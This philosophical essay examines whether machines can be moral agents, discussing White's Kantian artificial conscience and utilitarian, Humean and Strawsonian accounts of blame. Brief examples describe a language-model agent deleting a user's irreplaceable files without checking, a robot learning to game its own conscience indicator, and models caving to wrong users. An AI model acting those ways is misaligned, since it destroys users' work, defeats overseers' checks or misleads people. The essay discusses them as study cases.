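Kant moved lawgiving from the city into the individual. On White's reading, Kant's model is the political sovereign, who makes law and answers to no outside authority. Each rational agent has this kind of authority over herself, and she must use it as if she were making law for everyone. The result would be what Kant calls the kingdom of ends, a union of rational beings under common laws. Its members all make the laws they obey, and they treat themselves and each other as ends and never merely as means.

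Kant describes the kingdom of ends as an idea that people adopt in order to make real, through their own conduct, a community that does not yet exist. For example, a woman selling a house whose cellar floods every spring will keep quiet about the flooding if she considers only the price. But if she asks what law she could make for a community of buyers and sellers to which she also belongs, she will mention it, and that sale will go as it would in the kingdom of ends.

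White thinks this ideal also supplies the agent's motive. The agent imagines herself already living in the just community and acts as a resident of it would. White therefore describes her as motivated *from* an end and not *to* one, although people usually think of a goal as something they move towards. She must also intend to live in the situation her actions produce.

White departs from Kant by making every agent a sovereign. Kant says that only a being with no needs and unlimited power could be the sovereign of the kingdom of ends, so human beings can only be members. Unlike this sovereign, members can feel tempted to break the law they have made.

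### Conscience as a comparison

According to Kant, a person can look at herself in two ways: as a creature with needs in a particular place, and as a reasoning being who gives herself laws. White treats conscience as the structure that connects these points of view. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent takes in her situation and notices what she is inclined to do.
2. She withdraws from it in thought and imagines the best situation she could live in as both lawgiver and subject.
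3. She compares the action she is considering with that ideal. If they fit, she feels harmony; if they don't, she feels discord, and in serious cases contempt for herself.
4. She acts, compares the result with what she had imagined, and corrects herself.

White offers this as the "integrated being" that Wallach was looking for. The woman selling her house may want the money, fear a lawsuit and feel sorry for the buyers. Her conscience combines these into a single judgement about whether she could live with the sale.

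He also finds a version of the categorical imperative in a passage where Kant warns against tempting others into acts that their own consciences would later condemn. On this version, a man does wrong when he hands his car keys to a friend who has been drinking, even though she is the one who decides to drive.

The last step in the process suggests a way to compare machines. White thinks that what an agent counts as an error may be a reliable sign of whether its conscience works. Two delivery robots might behave identically, each knocking over a cyclist and arriving four minutes late. If one then changes its route to save the four minutes and the other changes how it passes cyclists, they differ in what they count as an error.

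### The biology of self-maintenance

To show that a machine could have this structure, White borrows several ideas from biology and cognitive science. The main one is autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts. For example, a cell's metabolism builds the membrane that holds together the chemicals the metabolism needs. A bread machine isn't autopoietic, because it makes bread and somebody else has to make and repair the machine. Living things also shape the surroundings they depend on, which White calls their niche. A beaver, for instance, builds a dam to create the pond it needs.

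Homeostasis is the process by which a system keeps itself in balance as conditions change, the way the body regulates its temperature. White follows the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio in holding that feelings reflect how easily life processes are running. We come to feel good about things that help us and bad about things that threaten us, and by adulthood almost every object evokes some emotion.

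Decoupling makes a system depend less directly on its immediate environment. White's simplest example is a micelle, a tiny ball of soap-like molecules whose outer layer shields the inside from the surrounding water. In humans, language takes decoupling much further, because words and principles let people compare situations that do not exist, an ability that Kant's universal law test requires.

White's argument from these ideas to morality is scattered over many pages, but it goes something like this:

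1. An autonomous system acts to preserve the conditions that let it go on acting.
2. For an agent that can think beyond the here and now, those conditions include its society and its ideals as well as its body.
3. The world that best supports such an agent's free action also supports the free action of every other rational being.
4. That world is the kingdom of ends, so an autonomous agent that works as it should will aim at it.

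Conscience would then do for an agent's whole world what homeostasis does for its body. None of the steps mentions flesh.

### Ziemke's objection

The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke used the same biology to reach the opposite conclusion. According to White, Ziemke distinguishes *phenomenal* autonomy, which people ascribe to a thing because it looks autonomous, from *noumenal* autonomy, which the thing really has. The terms echo Kant's distinction between things as they appear and things as they are in themselves. Ziemke holds that noumenal autonomy emerges only in systems that produce and organise themselves, and that robots have only phenomenal autonomy because they are not made of the right materials to do this.

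White draws on Kant, for whom an agent regards herself as a noumenon when she thinks of herself as a pure intelligence, outside the conditions of time. White takes being outside these conditions to mean being free from the pressure of bodily needs. This depends on how she thinks of herself and acts, whatever she is made of. Kant says she need only regard herself as the author of her own principles to be free.

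White thinks that moral agency requires needs that conflict with duty. Humans have such needs because of their bodies, but a machine could have others, perhaps for power or spare parts. He thinks that any further condition, such as a natural birth, begins to look like prejudice.

But Ziemke's condition is self-production, not natural birth, and White needs self-production to explain why an agent cares about anything. A cell has a stake in its membrane because it would soon die without it. A robot whose battery runs flat is unharmed and can be recharged the next day. White seems to want the explanation that self-production provides without having to require it. He could say that a future machine might produce and maintain itself, but that would leave out today's robots. Or he could say that a machine needs only the same pattern of comparing and correcting, but then he would need another reason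 why the outcome matters to it.

Kant can be quoted for or against extending moral agency to machines. He distinguished organisms, whose parts produce one another, from machines, whose parts only move one another, but he never made being an organism a condition of dignity.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* similarly argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On that view, real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If the same were true of autonomy, White could be right that a machine might be a moral agent but wrong to call the mode of embodiment "beside the point".

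### A light on the robot's chest

White thinks people could see a machine's conscience, though they cannot see each other's. He imagines a robot with a light that turns from blue to red as it moves from considering ideal actions to considering their opposites. A number on its chest would show how well it had acted, according to its own internal representations and feedback. He says that with such a display, the robot's morality would be guaranteed and self-evident. Once the readings were good, people might allow the robot to cover the display as a mark of dignity.

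The display would show how well the robot's actions fitted its own ideal, so people could trust the display only if the ideal was sound. White describes a robot zealot that feels great urgency about the gap between the world and its ideal. If that ideal were a town without foreigners, the light would stay blue while the robot drove them out, because its actions would fit its ideal.

Someone would therefore have to check the ideal, and probably install it. White writes that the artificial conscience would test possible ends against "established ideal primitives" and forbid those that did not fit, but he does not say who would establish the primitives. Elsewhere he criticises the roboticist Ronald Arkin for calling a pre-programmed control system for military robots a "moral governor", because, he argues, an agent under such control is not autonomous. If engineers choose the primitives, White's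 artificial conscience looks rather like Arkin's system with a display added.

In practice, engineers who used the light to measure success in training might get a robot that had learned to keep the light blue. They would need independent evidence that the light still tracked what the robot was doing.

### From balance to obligation

White extends the tendency towards balance down to molecules. Outside forces constantly move a real molecule in and out of strained arrangements, whereas a textbook drawing shows the arrangement with the least strain. White calls this least strained arrangement an ideal at which natural systems can be thought to aim, and he sees why people describe chlorine as "hungry" for electrons. He thinks a much more complex version of the same tendency draws moral agents towards the kingdom of ends.

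A molecule in a strained arrangement has done nothing wrong. Chlorine takes an electron when it can, but it makes no sense to say that it ought to. Living things come a little closer to having standards, since a heart can fail to do what the body needs. But tumours and criminal gangs also maintain themselves, so whether something helps a system last is a separate question from whether anyone ought to help that system last.

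People can also reduce strain in ways that have nothing to do with justice. A man who feels bad whenever he passes a homeless woman on his way to work can help her or take another street, and either may restore his balance. White would say, correctly, that only helping her brings him closer to the kingdom of ends. But then his obligation comes from the kingdom of ends, and the biology explains at most how he comes to feel it.

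That would be a respectable role for the biology, since Kant's account of how reason moves people is notoriously difficult. But it raises a further problem about pleasure. White says that in moral action "harmony comes first", whereas Kant says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that if a person must feel the pleasure before she will obey the law, her conduct belongs to the order of nature. The pleasure is moral only if the law comes before it. White could reply that he means harmony *with* the law, so the law still comes first. But then a machine would have to recognise the law before it could feel the harmony, and the tendency to balance could not give it that recognition.

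### What "properly configured" assumes

White claims that artificial agents can be moral and that, "properly configured, they must be". If proper configuration includes identifying with the kingdom of ends, the claim is true but uninformative, because an agent that wasn't moral wouldn't count as properly configured.

A properly configured agent could instead be defined as one that maintains itself, can detach itself from its surroundings in thought, and compares its situation with an ideal. This definition makes a real claim because it uses no moral terms, but a capable dictator seems to be a counterexample. He maintains himself and his regime, plans decades ahead, and measures his country against an ideal. His world supports his freedom of action very well because everyone else obeys him.

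The dictator shows that the third step of White's argument does not follow from the first two, because other people's lack of freedom may best support an agent's own. White could reply that dictators live in fear and that their regimes often fall, but some dictators die peacefully in old age. He would do better to borrow Hooker and Kim's argument that reasons are general. If the dictator's freedom gives him a reason to protect it, everyone else's freedom gives them the same reason. That argument may succeed, but it does not rely on self-maintenance.

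### Guaranteed goodness

White agrees with Tonkens that a Kantian agent must be free enough to act immorally sometimes. But by the end of the paper he describes "perfectly reliable" machines that can do no wrong, which he calls artificial moral angels. Such machines would have a holy will, and so no duties, and they would lack the tension between need and duty that White requires.

Some of his remarks suggest a more modest claim. He says that an agent in harmony with the kingdom of ends would be very reluctant to leave it, and that the force needed to pull the agent away measures its dignity. With humans, he adds, only torture has revealed how much force is needed, and it has done so unreliably. If enough force could move the agent, wrongdoing is very unlikely but still possible. This fits Kant's view of freedom, but it means that engineers could strongly expect good conduct without being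 able to guarantee it.

White could keep the guarantee by saying that an agent who does wrong was not autonomous at the time, and his remarks about the bad man suggest this view. But then nobody would ever do wrong autonomously, and it would be hard to see how anyone could deserve blame. Henry Sidgwick made this complaint about Kant in 1888, arguing that Kant used "freedom" both for acting rationally and for the power to choose between right and wrong. Kant's later work on religion offers a reply, which is that bad people freely choose to put self-love above the moral law. White needs a similar account of wrongdoing, but he would have to give up the guarantee to adopt one.

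### How much is still Kant or Aristotle

White calls his method landscaping, a word he adapts from Beavers, so he does not claim to leave the old theories unchanged. He keeps Aristotle's idea of the political animal and his emphasis on moral education, but makes almost no use of practical wisdom, which an agent would need to decide what justice requires in a particular case. For example, a farmer cannot work out her fair share from an ideal of a just community when her neighbour has more children and she has more cattle.

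White departs from Kant most on dignity. Kant says that dignity has no price or equivalent, and that even a vicious man deserves respect as a human being. White's agents earn dignity through their actions, to a degree that could in principle be measured, and can lose their claim to it by acting against the community. A machine might therefore earn considerable dignity, and a selfish enough human being might lose the protection that Kant thought nobody could lose.

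So White's theory is new, though it has a Kantian ideal and an Aristotelian idea of membership. White therefore cannot rely on the authority of Kant or Aristotle for steps that neither took, such as the one from self-maintenance to justice, though being new is not in itself an objection to the theory.

### The charge of functionalism

The philosopher Charles Lassiter argues that White's view is strongly committed to functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. Functionalists often compare minds to programs that could run on different machines. Lassiter's reading is understandable because White says that any number of artificial systems could work by his "embodied logic", and he dismisses the question of what the agent's harmony would feel like.

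Lassiter thinks 4E cognition gives good reason to resist functionalism. This is, broadly, the view that thinking is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended, so that it depends on a body and its surroundings as well as on what happens in the head. He proposes looking instead at how the moral community responds to a machine. His criticism is awkward for White, who concludes that the kind of body does not matter to minds but takes his biology from people who think that living bodies do matter. Varela, one of White's main authorities on autopoiesis, also helped to found the enactive approach.

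The charge does not refute White, since many philosophers are functionalists. A functionalist can even agree that bodies matter, as long as they matter because of what they do. The harder problem is how detailed the description of a conscience has to be. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and acts to close the gap, so it would have a conscience if comparison and correction were enough. White would add that the agent must author its own principles, imagine other worlds, and intend to live in the one it makes. Each addition excludes more machines. A sufficiently detailed description might fit only living things, and White gives no reason to stop short of that.

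Rasmus Gahrn-Andersen approaches robots through phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. He focuses on how people perceive robots, regardless of whether the robots have minds or consciousness. If Gahrn-Andersen is right, White is mistaken to look for a structure inside the machine. White could answer by drawing on his earlier chapter, which grants that people often give things moral status by treating them as if they had intentions, whatever is going on inside them. People can be wrong to do so, as they would be about a robot that starts a fire in order to look like a hero. Studying how people experience that robot can explain why it fools them, but they would need to know something about its aims to discover that they had been fooled.

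### The five test agents

A competent adult has everything White requires, including needs, the ability to imagine other worlds, and a conscience that compares them. His account has more trouble with adults who use these abilities badly. White can explain why tenants blame a landlord who cheats them if he counts the landlord as a moral agent with a poor conscience, but not if he counts only good people as moral agents.

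White deals better with the three-year-old. The child maintains herself, with help, and feels discord when her mother is angry. But her ideal world is small, perhaps a house where nobody takes her toys, and she struggles to imagine it from her brother's point of view. As she grows up, her ideal includes more people, and she gets better at stepping back from what she wants at the moment. White says moral agents become moral through education, so he can explain why responsibility comes gradually.

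The dog also maintains itself and has feelings, and it may hide under the table when the family quarrels. By White's standards it has minimal autonomy, which is more than any present robot has. But without language it cannot form a principle or describe a better household, so it does not legislate and is not a moral agent.

White allows self-maintenance to extend to social systems, so a company could qualify. A firm can replace all its staff over forty years and carry on, much as a body replaces its cells. Its directors can compare what it does with a published ideal and correct its conduct. The firm would be a moral agent if that ideal included the people it affects and actually guided its decisions. A firm whose only standard was its own survival would resemble Aristotle's man without a city. Given White's view of feeling, it would not matter whether the firm feels anything.

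A language-model agent is very good at decoupling that depends on language. It can describe the kingdom of ends, compare a proposed action with it, and explain the difference. But technicians maintain the computers it runs on, and it does nothing to produce its own parts. It may have a source of tension, because training can give it a strong tendency to finish a task, which can conflict with its other commitments.

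It falls furthest short of White's requirement that an agent live in the situation it creates. If it drafts parking rules for a town, it will never have to park under them. An agent that kept its memory and looked after the same shop's accounts for years would come closer, because its careless entries would make its later work harder. That would give it a practical reason to keep honest books, though a swindler who needs accurate records has the same reason.

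## Utilitarian and Humean accounts of who can be praised or blamed

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the available one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone's equally. They do not ask whether the agent acted from duty, had a good character or gave itself the law. Utilitarianism therefore seems not to require the conditions in Kant, Aristotle and White that are hard for machines to meet, and it looks like the easiest traditional theory to extend to them.

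Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, makes this case for consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. He imagines two self-driving cars side by side on a crowded motorway, one carrying five people and the other one. A human driver swerves towards the car with five. If that car brakes or speeds up, it may start a pile-up. But the cars can communicate, and if the one with a single passenger drives off the road, the other can move into its lane. Both cars calculate that this harms the fewest people, so they do it. The plan works only if they share an impartial standard, since a car that always protected its own passenger would stay where it was. Manna and Nath argue similarly when they reject the Kantian machine and propose a "utility-based" performer instead.

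The dead passenger's family would want to know who was to blame, and they could not learn that from the calculation. Della Foresta assumes without argument that a machine with general intelligence would be a moral agent. Yet his definition of a right act already depends on an idea of an agent, because it compares the alternatives "within the agent's power". This excludes a boulder that rolls onto the motorway, which had no alternatives, but not a thermostat, which can switch the heating on or off. Nobody thinks a thermostat acts wrongly when it heats an empty house. Utilitarians still have to explain which things act, and which of those it makes sense to praise or blame.

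### Praise as an act with consequences

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) judges praise, like any other act, by its results. When a utilitarian calls a quality praiseworthy, he means that praising it is a good way to get more of it. He considers "not the usefulness of the quality, but the usefulness of the praise". The historian W. E. H. Lecky had objected that the selfish wish to accumulate wealth does more good in the end than generosity, though nobody calls it a virtue. Sidgwick replies that people have plenty of self-love without encouragement. He adds that opinion changes when a useful trait such as resentment runs short, and people then criticise a man who never resents anything as tame.

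A good disposition can also lead to a wrong act. A bank clerk who refuses to bend a rule for a desperate customer may do more harm than good in that case, but a bank does better with scrupulous clerks. Sidgwick thinks a utilitarian can disapprove of her refusal and still admire the disposition behind it.

Sidgwick defines responsibility in the same way. Calling someone responsible for a harmful act means that it is right to punish him for it, mainly to deter him and others from doing the same. Sidgwick offers this definition to determinists, who think that earlier causes fix everything people do. The definition removes Manna and Nath's main objection to machines, that they are deterministic, because punishment can prevent harmful acts only by affecting what people do next.

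J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view half a century later in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961), which attacks the libertarian theory that a free choice is not simply the effect of earlier causes. He considers a schoolboy who has not done his homework. If the boy is not clever enough to do it, threatening him is pointless because threats do not make anyone cleverer. If he was lazy and climbed a tree instead, a threat might have kept him at his desk. Blame is therefore appropriate for laziness, because blame can change it. Smart thinks the teacher can also be right to say that the lazy boy could have done his homework, even if heredity and upbringing caused his laziness.

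Smart thought people should go on grading each other's moral qualities but stop judging each other, though ordinary blame involves both. Grading someone means saying how good or bad he is in some respect, much as a greengrocer grades apples. Judging him adds that he is answerable in some deeper way for being like that.

### One lost manuscript

Suppose Nora has spent four years writing a history of her family, and somebody destroys the only copy. What would blaming the culprit change?

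In one version, Nora's brother Tom throws the manuscript out while clearing the table for dinner, because he doesn't bother to look at it. Her fury gives him a motive to look next time, and he can apply the lesson to things nothing like paper, such as a voicemail from someone who has died. He can also apologise, ring their cousins and help her rebuild the lost chapters. Friends who hear the story may take more care too.

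If Nora's three-year-old niece puts the manuscript in the bath, a short scolding may teach her that Nora's papers are not toys. A month of coldness would only frighten her, because she would not connect it with what she did. On Smart's account, she can be blamed a little now, and more as she grows up and blame becomes more effective.

If the dog chews it up, shouting at him an hour later probably teaches him only to be afraid when Nora comes home. Rewarding him for chewing something else would work better, and closing the study door would work better still.

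In the last version, the history is a file on Nora's laptop. She asks a language-model agent to free up space, and it deletes the folder containing the file without checking for a backup. When she complains, it apologises, and it may well check for backups during the rest of that session. By next week the complaint may have no effect unless the software has stored a note of it. Nora could write a standing instruction or take away the agent's permission to delete files. The developer could retrain the model on thousands of tasks in which some files have no backup, rewarding it when it checks. That could change how every copy of the new version behaves without anyone telling them about Nora's complaint.

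The same reasoning applies to a removal firm that lost the manuscript, since a fine might lead it to label its boxes. In every case a utilitarian can ask what a response would change and what its drawbacks would be. This gives one standard that applies in the same sense to all five test agents. It also explains why sensible people treat a child differently from her uncle without supposing that people acquire a mysterious power called free will at a certain age.

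### Blame and adjustment

Suppose a pill would make Tom careful. If blame is only a way of changing what he does, Nora should use the pill or a reproach, whichever works better. But Tom can answer a reproach. He might point out that Nora had told him everything on the table was rubbish, and then she ought to withdraw the reproach. He can't answer a pill in this way, and the dog can't answer a reproach by arguing that Nora should have left the door open.

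P. F. Strawson objected in 1962 that the utilitarian account leaves out what people express when they resent a wrong. Beavers's fear that responsibility would be reduced to causal responsibility also applies to this account. If all that matters is where to intervene, reproaching Tom, retraining the agent and mending a leaking pipe differ only in technique.

A further difficulty is that punishment can also change other people's behavior. When medieval courts hanged a pig, nearby farmers may have mended their fences, but that would not make the pig responsible. Sidgwick could reply that punishment must be able to deter the offender as well as others. But a man who confesses to a fraud on his deathbed is plainly responsible, even though no punishment can deter him now. His responsibility must therefore depend partly on what kind of agent he was when he falsified the accounts, and not only on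 what blaming him today would achieve.

A utilitarian can say that the kind of changeability that matters for praise and blame is responsiveness to reasons, which most changeable things lack. Sidgwick comes close to this when he explains why people feel that virtue differs in kind from the excellence of a machine or a fertile field. He says people can achieve virtue, at least to some extent, by an immediate effort of will. They mainly lack a motive, which praise or blame can supply, whereas neither can make a field fertile.

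On this version, blame works by getting the agent to grasp a reason. When Nora complains, she points out to Tom that the manuscript was irreplaceable. If he takes that in, he will be more careful with other irreplaceable things, and no more careful with old newspapers. If her complaint is unfair, he can see that too, and it gives him no reason to change. A pill, by contrast, would work equally well whether or not he had done anything wrong. The dying fraudster also counts as responsible, because he could have responded to reasons when he committed the fraud.

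Researchers could test a language-model agent for this. After a complaint like Nora's, they could see whether it checks before overwriting the only recording of an interview or cancelling a phone number that someone needs for her bank, but still clears temporary files without checking. They could also scold it unfairly for deleting a file that the user had told it to delete. An agent that apologises just as readily for that is responding to displeasure, not to reasons. Language models have often given in to users who were wrong, so the unfair complaint is probably the harder test.

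An agent might pass both tests within a session but retain nothing from it afterwards. A man with severe amnesia is in a similar position. People hesitate to blame him for things he cannot remember, even if he could weigh reasons when he did them. An agent that recorded complaints, judged whether they were fair and consulted them later would be a better candidate for blame.

Retraining as developers usually do it is closer to the pill, because a reward works whether or not the model deserved it, and the model cannot contest it. Retraining may still produce an agent that responds to reasons better than the old one did. A good night's sleep can also make Tom respond better to reasons, but sending him to bed does not hold him responsible.

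A utilitarian has two sound reasons to care how the change comes about. A lesson that someone understands carries over to new cases, and a person who can answer back may show that the rule was a bad one. Both reasons depend on the facts. If the pill produced the same understanding and the same willingness to object, more cheaply and with no ill effects, a utilitarian would have to recommend it. Many people would still think that Tom owed Nora an apology. The utilitarian can count the comfort that an apology would give her, but she might also get some comfort from shouting at the laptop, so comfort alone does not explain why Tom would owe her an apology.

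The plain version of the account covers all five test agents, but it has almost no concept of an agent, since the dog qualifies just by being trainable. A utilitarian could reduce this problem by using separate words, as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders do when they call some machines accountable but not responsible. The version based on reasons has a more substantial concept of an agent but covers fewer cases. It excludes the dog and counts Tom as responsible, the niece as partly responsible, and the firm as responsible if complaints can reach the people who set its policy and change their minds. Whether the language-model agent qualifies depends on the tests and on whether it remembers.

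### Character and the peach tree

David Hume starts from character. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that people approve of qualities of mind that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others. Honesty is useful to others, prudence is useful to the person who has it, and cheerfulness is agreeable to everyone present. This approval is a feeling, and Hume thinks the final verdict on a character probably depends on an inner sense that nature has made universal in our species.

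For Hume, a single act matters mainly as a sign of a lasting trait. He compares a person to a peach tree, which is better than its neighbour if it bears more or better fruit, and no worse in a year when snails eat the peaches. By the same reasoning, if Tom throws out his sister's only copy of a manuscript, he is no more careless than a man who does the same when his sister happens to have another copy. Hume admits that people feel more warmly towards someone whose good qualities do some good, but he thinks that on reflection they judge a person with the same qualities and worse luck to be just as good.

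Much of this suits machines. Engineers can measure a stable tendency, as Stenseke did with honesty, courage and generosity. Where a trait came from also does not matter. Ernie, the man Diana designed atom by atom, would be kind if he had a lasting disposition to kindness, whatever she had planned for him. Hume even counts wit and good memory as merits, though nobody acquires much of either by trying.

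A peach tree also has lasting and useful qualities, but nobody calls it virtuous. Adam Smith, a friend of Hume's, complained that on such a theory people would praise a man for the same reason that they commend a chest of drawers. Hume had already answered in a footnote that a useful object is not virtuous because the feeling it excites is weak and lacks the affection and esteem that people have for a good magistrate. Similarly, he argues, an object may have as fine a colour and proportions as a human figure, but nobody can be in love with it. He attributes talk of the "virtues" of herbs and minerals to a caprice of language.

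If Hume means only that people do not in fact esteem objects, that is a poor reason for excluding machines. Some people now say they love a chatbot, and many more thank one. The exclusion would no longer hold wherever such feelings became common, and a machine's virtue would depend on how charming its makers had made it.

Hume seems to mean more, because he calls "thinking rational beings" the only *proper* objects of these feelings. A sailor can love his boat and still be wrong to esteem it. That principle excludes the chest of drawers, but whether it excludes a language-model agent depends on whether the agent thinks. Hume describes the excluded object as "insensible" and inanimate, and he had no reason to consider something that could argue about justice while perhaps feeling nothing. Dogs are nearly the opposite case, since they feel a great deal but cannot argue.

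To explain why thinking makes the difference, Hume appeals to the original constitution of human nature, and adds that a small change in the object can destroy a feeling even if its qualities stay the same. Suppose a widow gets kind and sensible letters from a stranger for months, then learns that a program wrote them. Her esteem may vanish, as Hume would predict, but that alone doesn't show whether she has corrected a mistake or given in to a prejudice. Hume's own illustration shows the risk of relying on such feelings. He says that the same beauty in a person of the other sex excites no desire, unless nature is "extremely perverted". He mistook a common pattern of feeling for a standard of proper feeling, and that mistake harmed gay people for a long time.

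Hume suggests a better principle elsewhere in the same discussion. He asks whether anyone out walking would tread as willingly on another man's gouty toes as on the hard pavement. Someone with ordinary humanity steps round the toes because treading on them would hurt the man. So a Humean could say that a trait such as kindness is a virtue only if it includes concern for the people it benefits. That rules out a medicinal herb, which benefits the sick without any regard for them, and a delivery robot that avoids toes exactly as it avoids bollards.

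A Humean account that requires concern for others does not obviously rule out praising or blaming a robot that gives a limping man more room than it gives a bollard, slows down when he looks frightened, and keeps doing both when this takes longer and nobody is checking. The robot has some concern if concern is a stable disposition to take account of how things go for people, but not if concern has to be felt and the robot has no feelings. Hume would probably have required the feeling, since he traces morality to sympathy with other people's happiness and misery. He also says that a man unmoved by these would be equally indifferent to virtue and vice. A robot without feelings could therefore not make moral judgements in Hume's sense, though it might still be a fit object of them if concern did not have to be felt.

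Hume's account can cover any thinking being with a settled character, natural or artificial, and it avoids the disputes about free will and design. It fits companies less well, because customers may esteem a firm for a century of honest dealing even though the only thinking beings in it are its staff. A more serious problem is that the account doesn't separate having a good character from being responsible. People are right to be fond of the sweet-natured three-year-old and the loyal dog, but neither has to answer for anything. A Humean could add Sidgwick's condition that people can achieve virtue to some extent by voluntary effort, which would separate kindness from a good memory. But responsibility would then depend on what an agent can do about its character, which is not Hume's explanation. On Hume's own terms, Nora could judge Tom's carelessness accurately without ever asking him why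 he threw her manuscript away.

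## Accounts on which a community makes someone a moral agent

The accounts so far base moral agency on a feature of the candidate, such as a will that gives itself the law, a settled character or the ability to respond to reasons. Other philosophers start with how people interact with one another. Some think nobody could be a moral agent without such interactions. A few go further and hold that a community can make something a moral agent by treating it as one, in which case it would be partly up to us whether machines are moral agents.

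### Resentment and the demand for goodwill

When Nora asks Tom why he threw out her manuscript, she wants to know how little he cared, as well as whether he will do it again. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, begins with how much people mind whether others care about them. A man who treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you would not resent the accident. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and the like *reactive attitudes*. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, describes them as responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show towards each other and themselves.

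These attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another some goodwill. Nora resents Tom's carelessness on her own account, her friends can be indignant on her behalf, and Tom can feel guilty. Strawson doubts that an ordinary human being could have one of these responses fully without any trace of the others.

Tom might say "You told me it was rubbish" or "Somebody pushed me". Philosophers now call such pleas excuses. If Nora accepts one, she stops resenting what he did, because it did not express indifference to her. She still regards him as a responsible person, and she would resent him if he did it again without an excuse. Other pleas, called exemptions, concern the agent rather than the act, such as "He's only a child" or "His mind has been systematically perverted". Someone who accepts an exemption stops making the usual demand of that agent, at least for the time being.

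People who exempt someone tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*. They see him as a person to manage, treat, train or avoid. They may fear, pity or even love him, but they cannot resent him or feel grateful to him. They can talk and negotiate with him, but they can only pretend to reason with him. People sometimes take this attitude towards ordinary adults too, as a tired nurse might towards a rude patient. Strawson thinks nobody could keep it up towards everyone.

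A user who takes away a language-model agent's permission to delete files is managing it. If she argues with it about whether it should have checked for a backup, it is less clear whether she is reasoning with it or pretending to.

Strawson points out that determinism, if true, applies to adults as well as children, so it can't be why people exempt children from blame. Nor is it a reason to exempt machines, though there may be other reasons. Strawson also thinks that parents can't treat a young child purely as a responsible person or purely as someone to be managed. Their scolding and the child's apologies begin as rehearsals and gradually become genuine.

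### What blame expresses

Strawson criticises a "one-eyed utilitarianism" that justifies blame and punishment only by their effects on behaviour. He cites the philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith, but the criticism applies equally to Smart. Strawson accepts that blame has useful effects, and that people may have good reason to drop a practice that turns out not to work. But he argues that blame and punishment also *express* attitudes, and that someone who describes only their effects is describing wrongdoers from the objective point of view, as cases for treatment.

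This helps explain why Tom owes Nora an apology, which her comfort alone did not explain. On Strawson's view, asking for forgiveness means admitting that you acted with an attitude others could properly resent, and giving up that attitude for the future. Forgiving means accepting this and ceasing to resent. A language-model agent can write a perfect apology, but it can't give up an attitude to Nora if it never had one, and it can't give up anything for the future if it keeps nothing from the conversation.

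McGeer (2014) nevertheless reads Strawson as a consequentialist. The lecture gives this reading some support, because Strawson says there that if people could choose whether to have reactive attitudes at all, they should decide by what human life would gain or lose. But he thinks nobody has that choice, because such attitudes come with living in a human society. For the same reason, he thinks the whole framework of attitudes neither needs nor allows an external justification.

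That argument doesn't carry over to machines. People lived together for thousands of years without software, and they still have some choice about whether to start resenting it. Developers have more choice, since they decide how far a product will invite gratitude or hurt feelings. Anyone who wants to extend the reactive attitudes to machines therefore has to give a reason, although Strawson needed none for having them towards other adults.

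### Anger at a printer

Charles Lassiter, who criticised White for functionalism, uses Strawson to propose that a machine counts as autonomous when members of the moral community adopt reactive attitudes in response to its actions. One attraction is that nobody has to settle what goes on inside the machine, just as Nora does not have to study Tom's brain before she resents him.

Suppose a printer jams just before a deadline and its owner kicks it in anger. If any anger were enough to make its target autonomous, she would have made the printer autonomous. Lassiter could say that the owner feels frustration rather than resentment, since she would be embarrassed if somebody asked what the printer had against her. That seems right, but she would be embarrassed because a printer can't have anything against anyone, which is a fact about printers rather than about her.

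He could instead require the attitude to be lasting and widely shared, which would exclude the owner's outburst. But the pigs that medieval courts tried would still count as moral agents if the whole village was sincerely indignant at them for years.

Failing to recognise people's autonomy has done far more harm than the opposite mistake. Slaveholders bought, trained and managed people, and many saw no need to justify themselves to them. If autonomy depended on the attitudes of recognised members of society, slaves would have become autonomous only when their owners changed their attitudes. Abolitionists could not then have said that the owners were failing to see autonomy that slaves already had.

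Lassiter could answer that slaves resented, thanked and forgave one another, and so formed a moral community whatever their owners thought. That is true, but it doesn't resolve cases where two communities disagree. If people in one town blame language-model agents and people in the next town find this ridiculous, then on Lassiter's account the same agent would be autonomous in the first town but not in the second, and neither town could be mistaken.

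Slaveholders also punished slaves for theft and insolence, so they did not always take the objective attitude. But they refused to accept the slaves' resentment of them. Strawson described a relationship in which each side makes demands and each can answer, and blame that runs in only one direction does not fit that description. People who blame a machine but would never listen to its complaint are not treating it as a member of their community either.

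Moral agency does not seem to depend on a community's acceptance in the way money does. Pieces of paper become money when a community accepts them, and people can't be wrong about some further fact that makes the paper money. Strawson's exemptions, however, are based on facts about the agent, such as that he lives in a world of delusion or has no moral sense, and people suspend their resentment because they believe these things. A view closer to his text is that a moral agent is someone from whom others can sensibly demand goodwill, because she can understand the demand, respond to it and make it of others. Lassiter's proposal would then describe how people recognise agents, not what makes something an agent.

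The community would still play a large part in making someone a moral agent. Parents help a child to become responsible by treating her as slightly more responsible than she is. Perhaps people could do the same for a machine that was able to learn from such treatment, but they cannot do it for a printer, which does not learn.

A community's attitudes often follow its prejudices, which is another reason not to let them decide who is a moral agent. *Who is responsible?* (2025) explores whether giving robots a gender leads to stereotypes and hostile reactions that people then extend to human beings. It argues that robots expose existing flaws in the practice of blaming more than they threaten a practice that works well. If attitudes created agency, a machine with a woman's voice might qualify more or less easily than the same machine with a man's.

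### Three kinds of responsibility

Some of these disputes arise because "responsible" has several senses. Gary Watson distinguished two of them in the 1990s. An act is *attributable* to you if it shows what you value, so that others can call it brave or cruel of you. You are *accountable* for it if others may also demand that you act otherwise, and hold it against you when you don't. David Shoemaker added *answerability*, which depends on whether you can weigh reasons and say why you acted as you did. For Shoemaker, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for other people.

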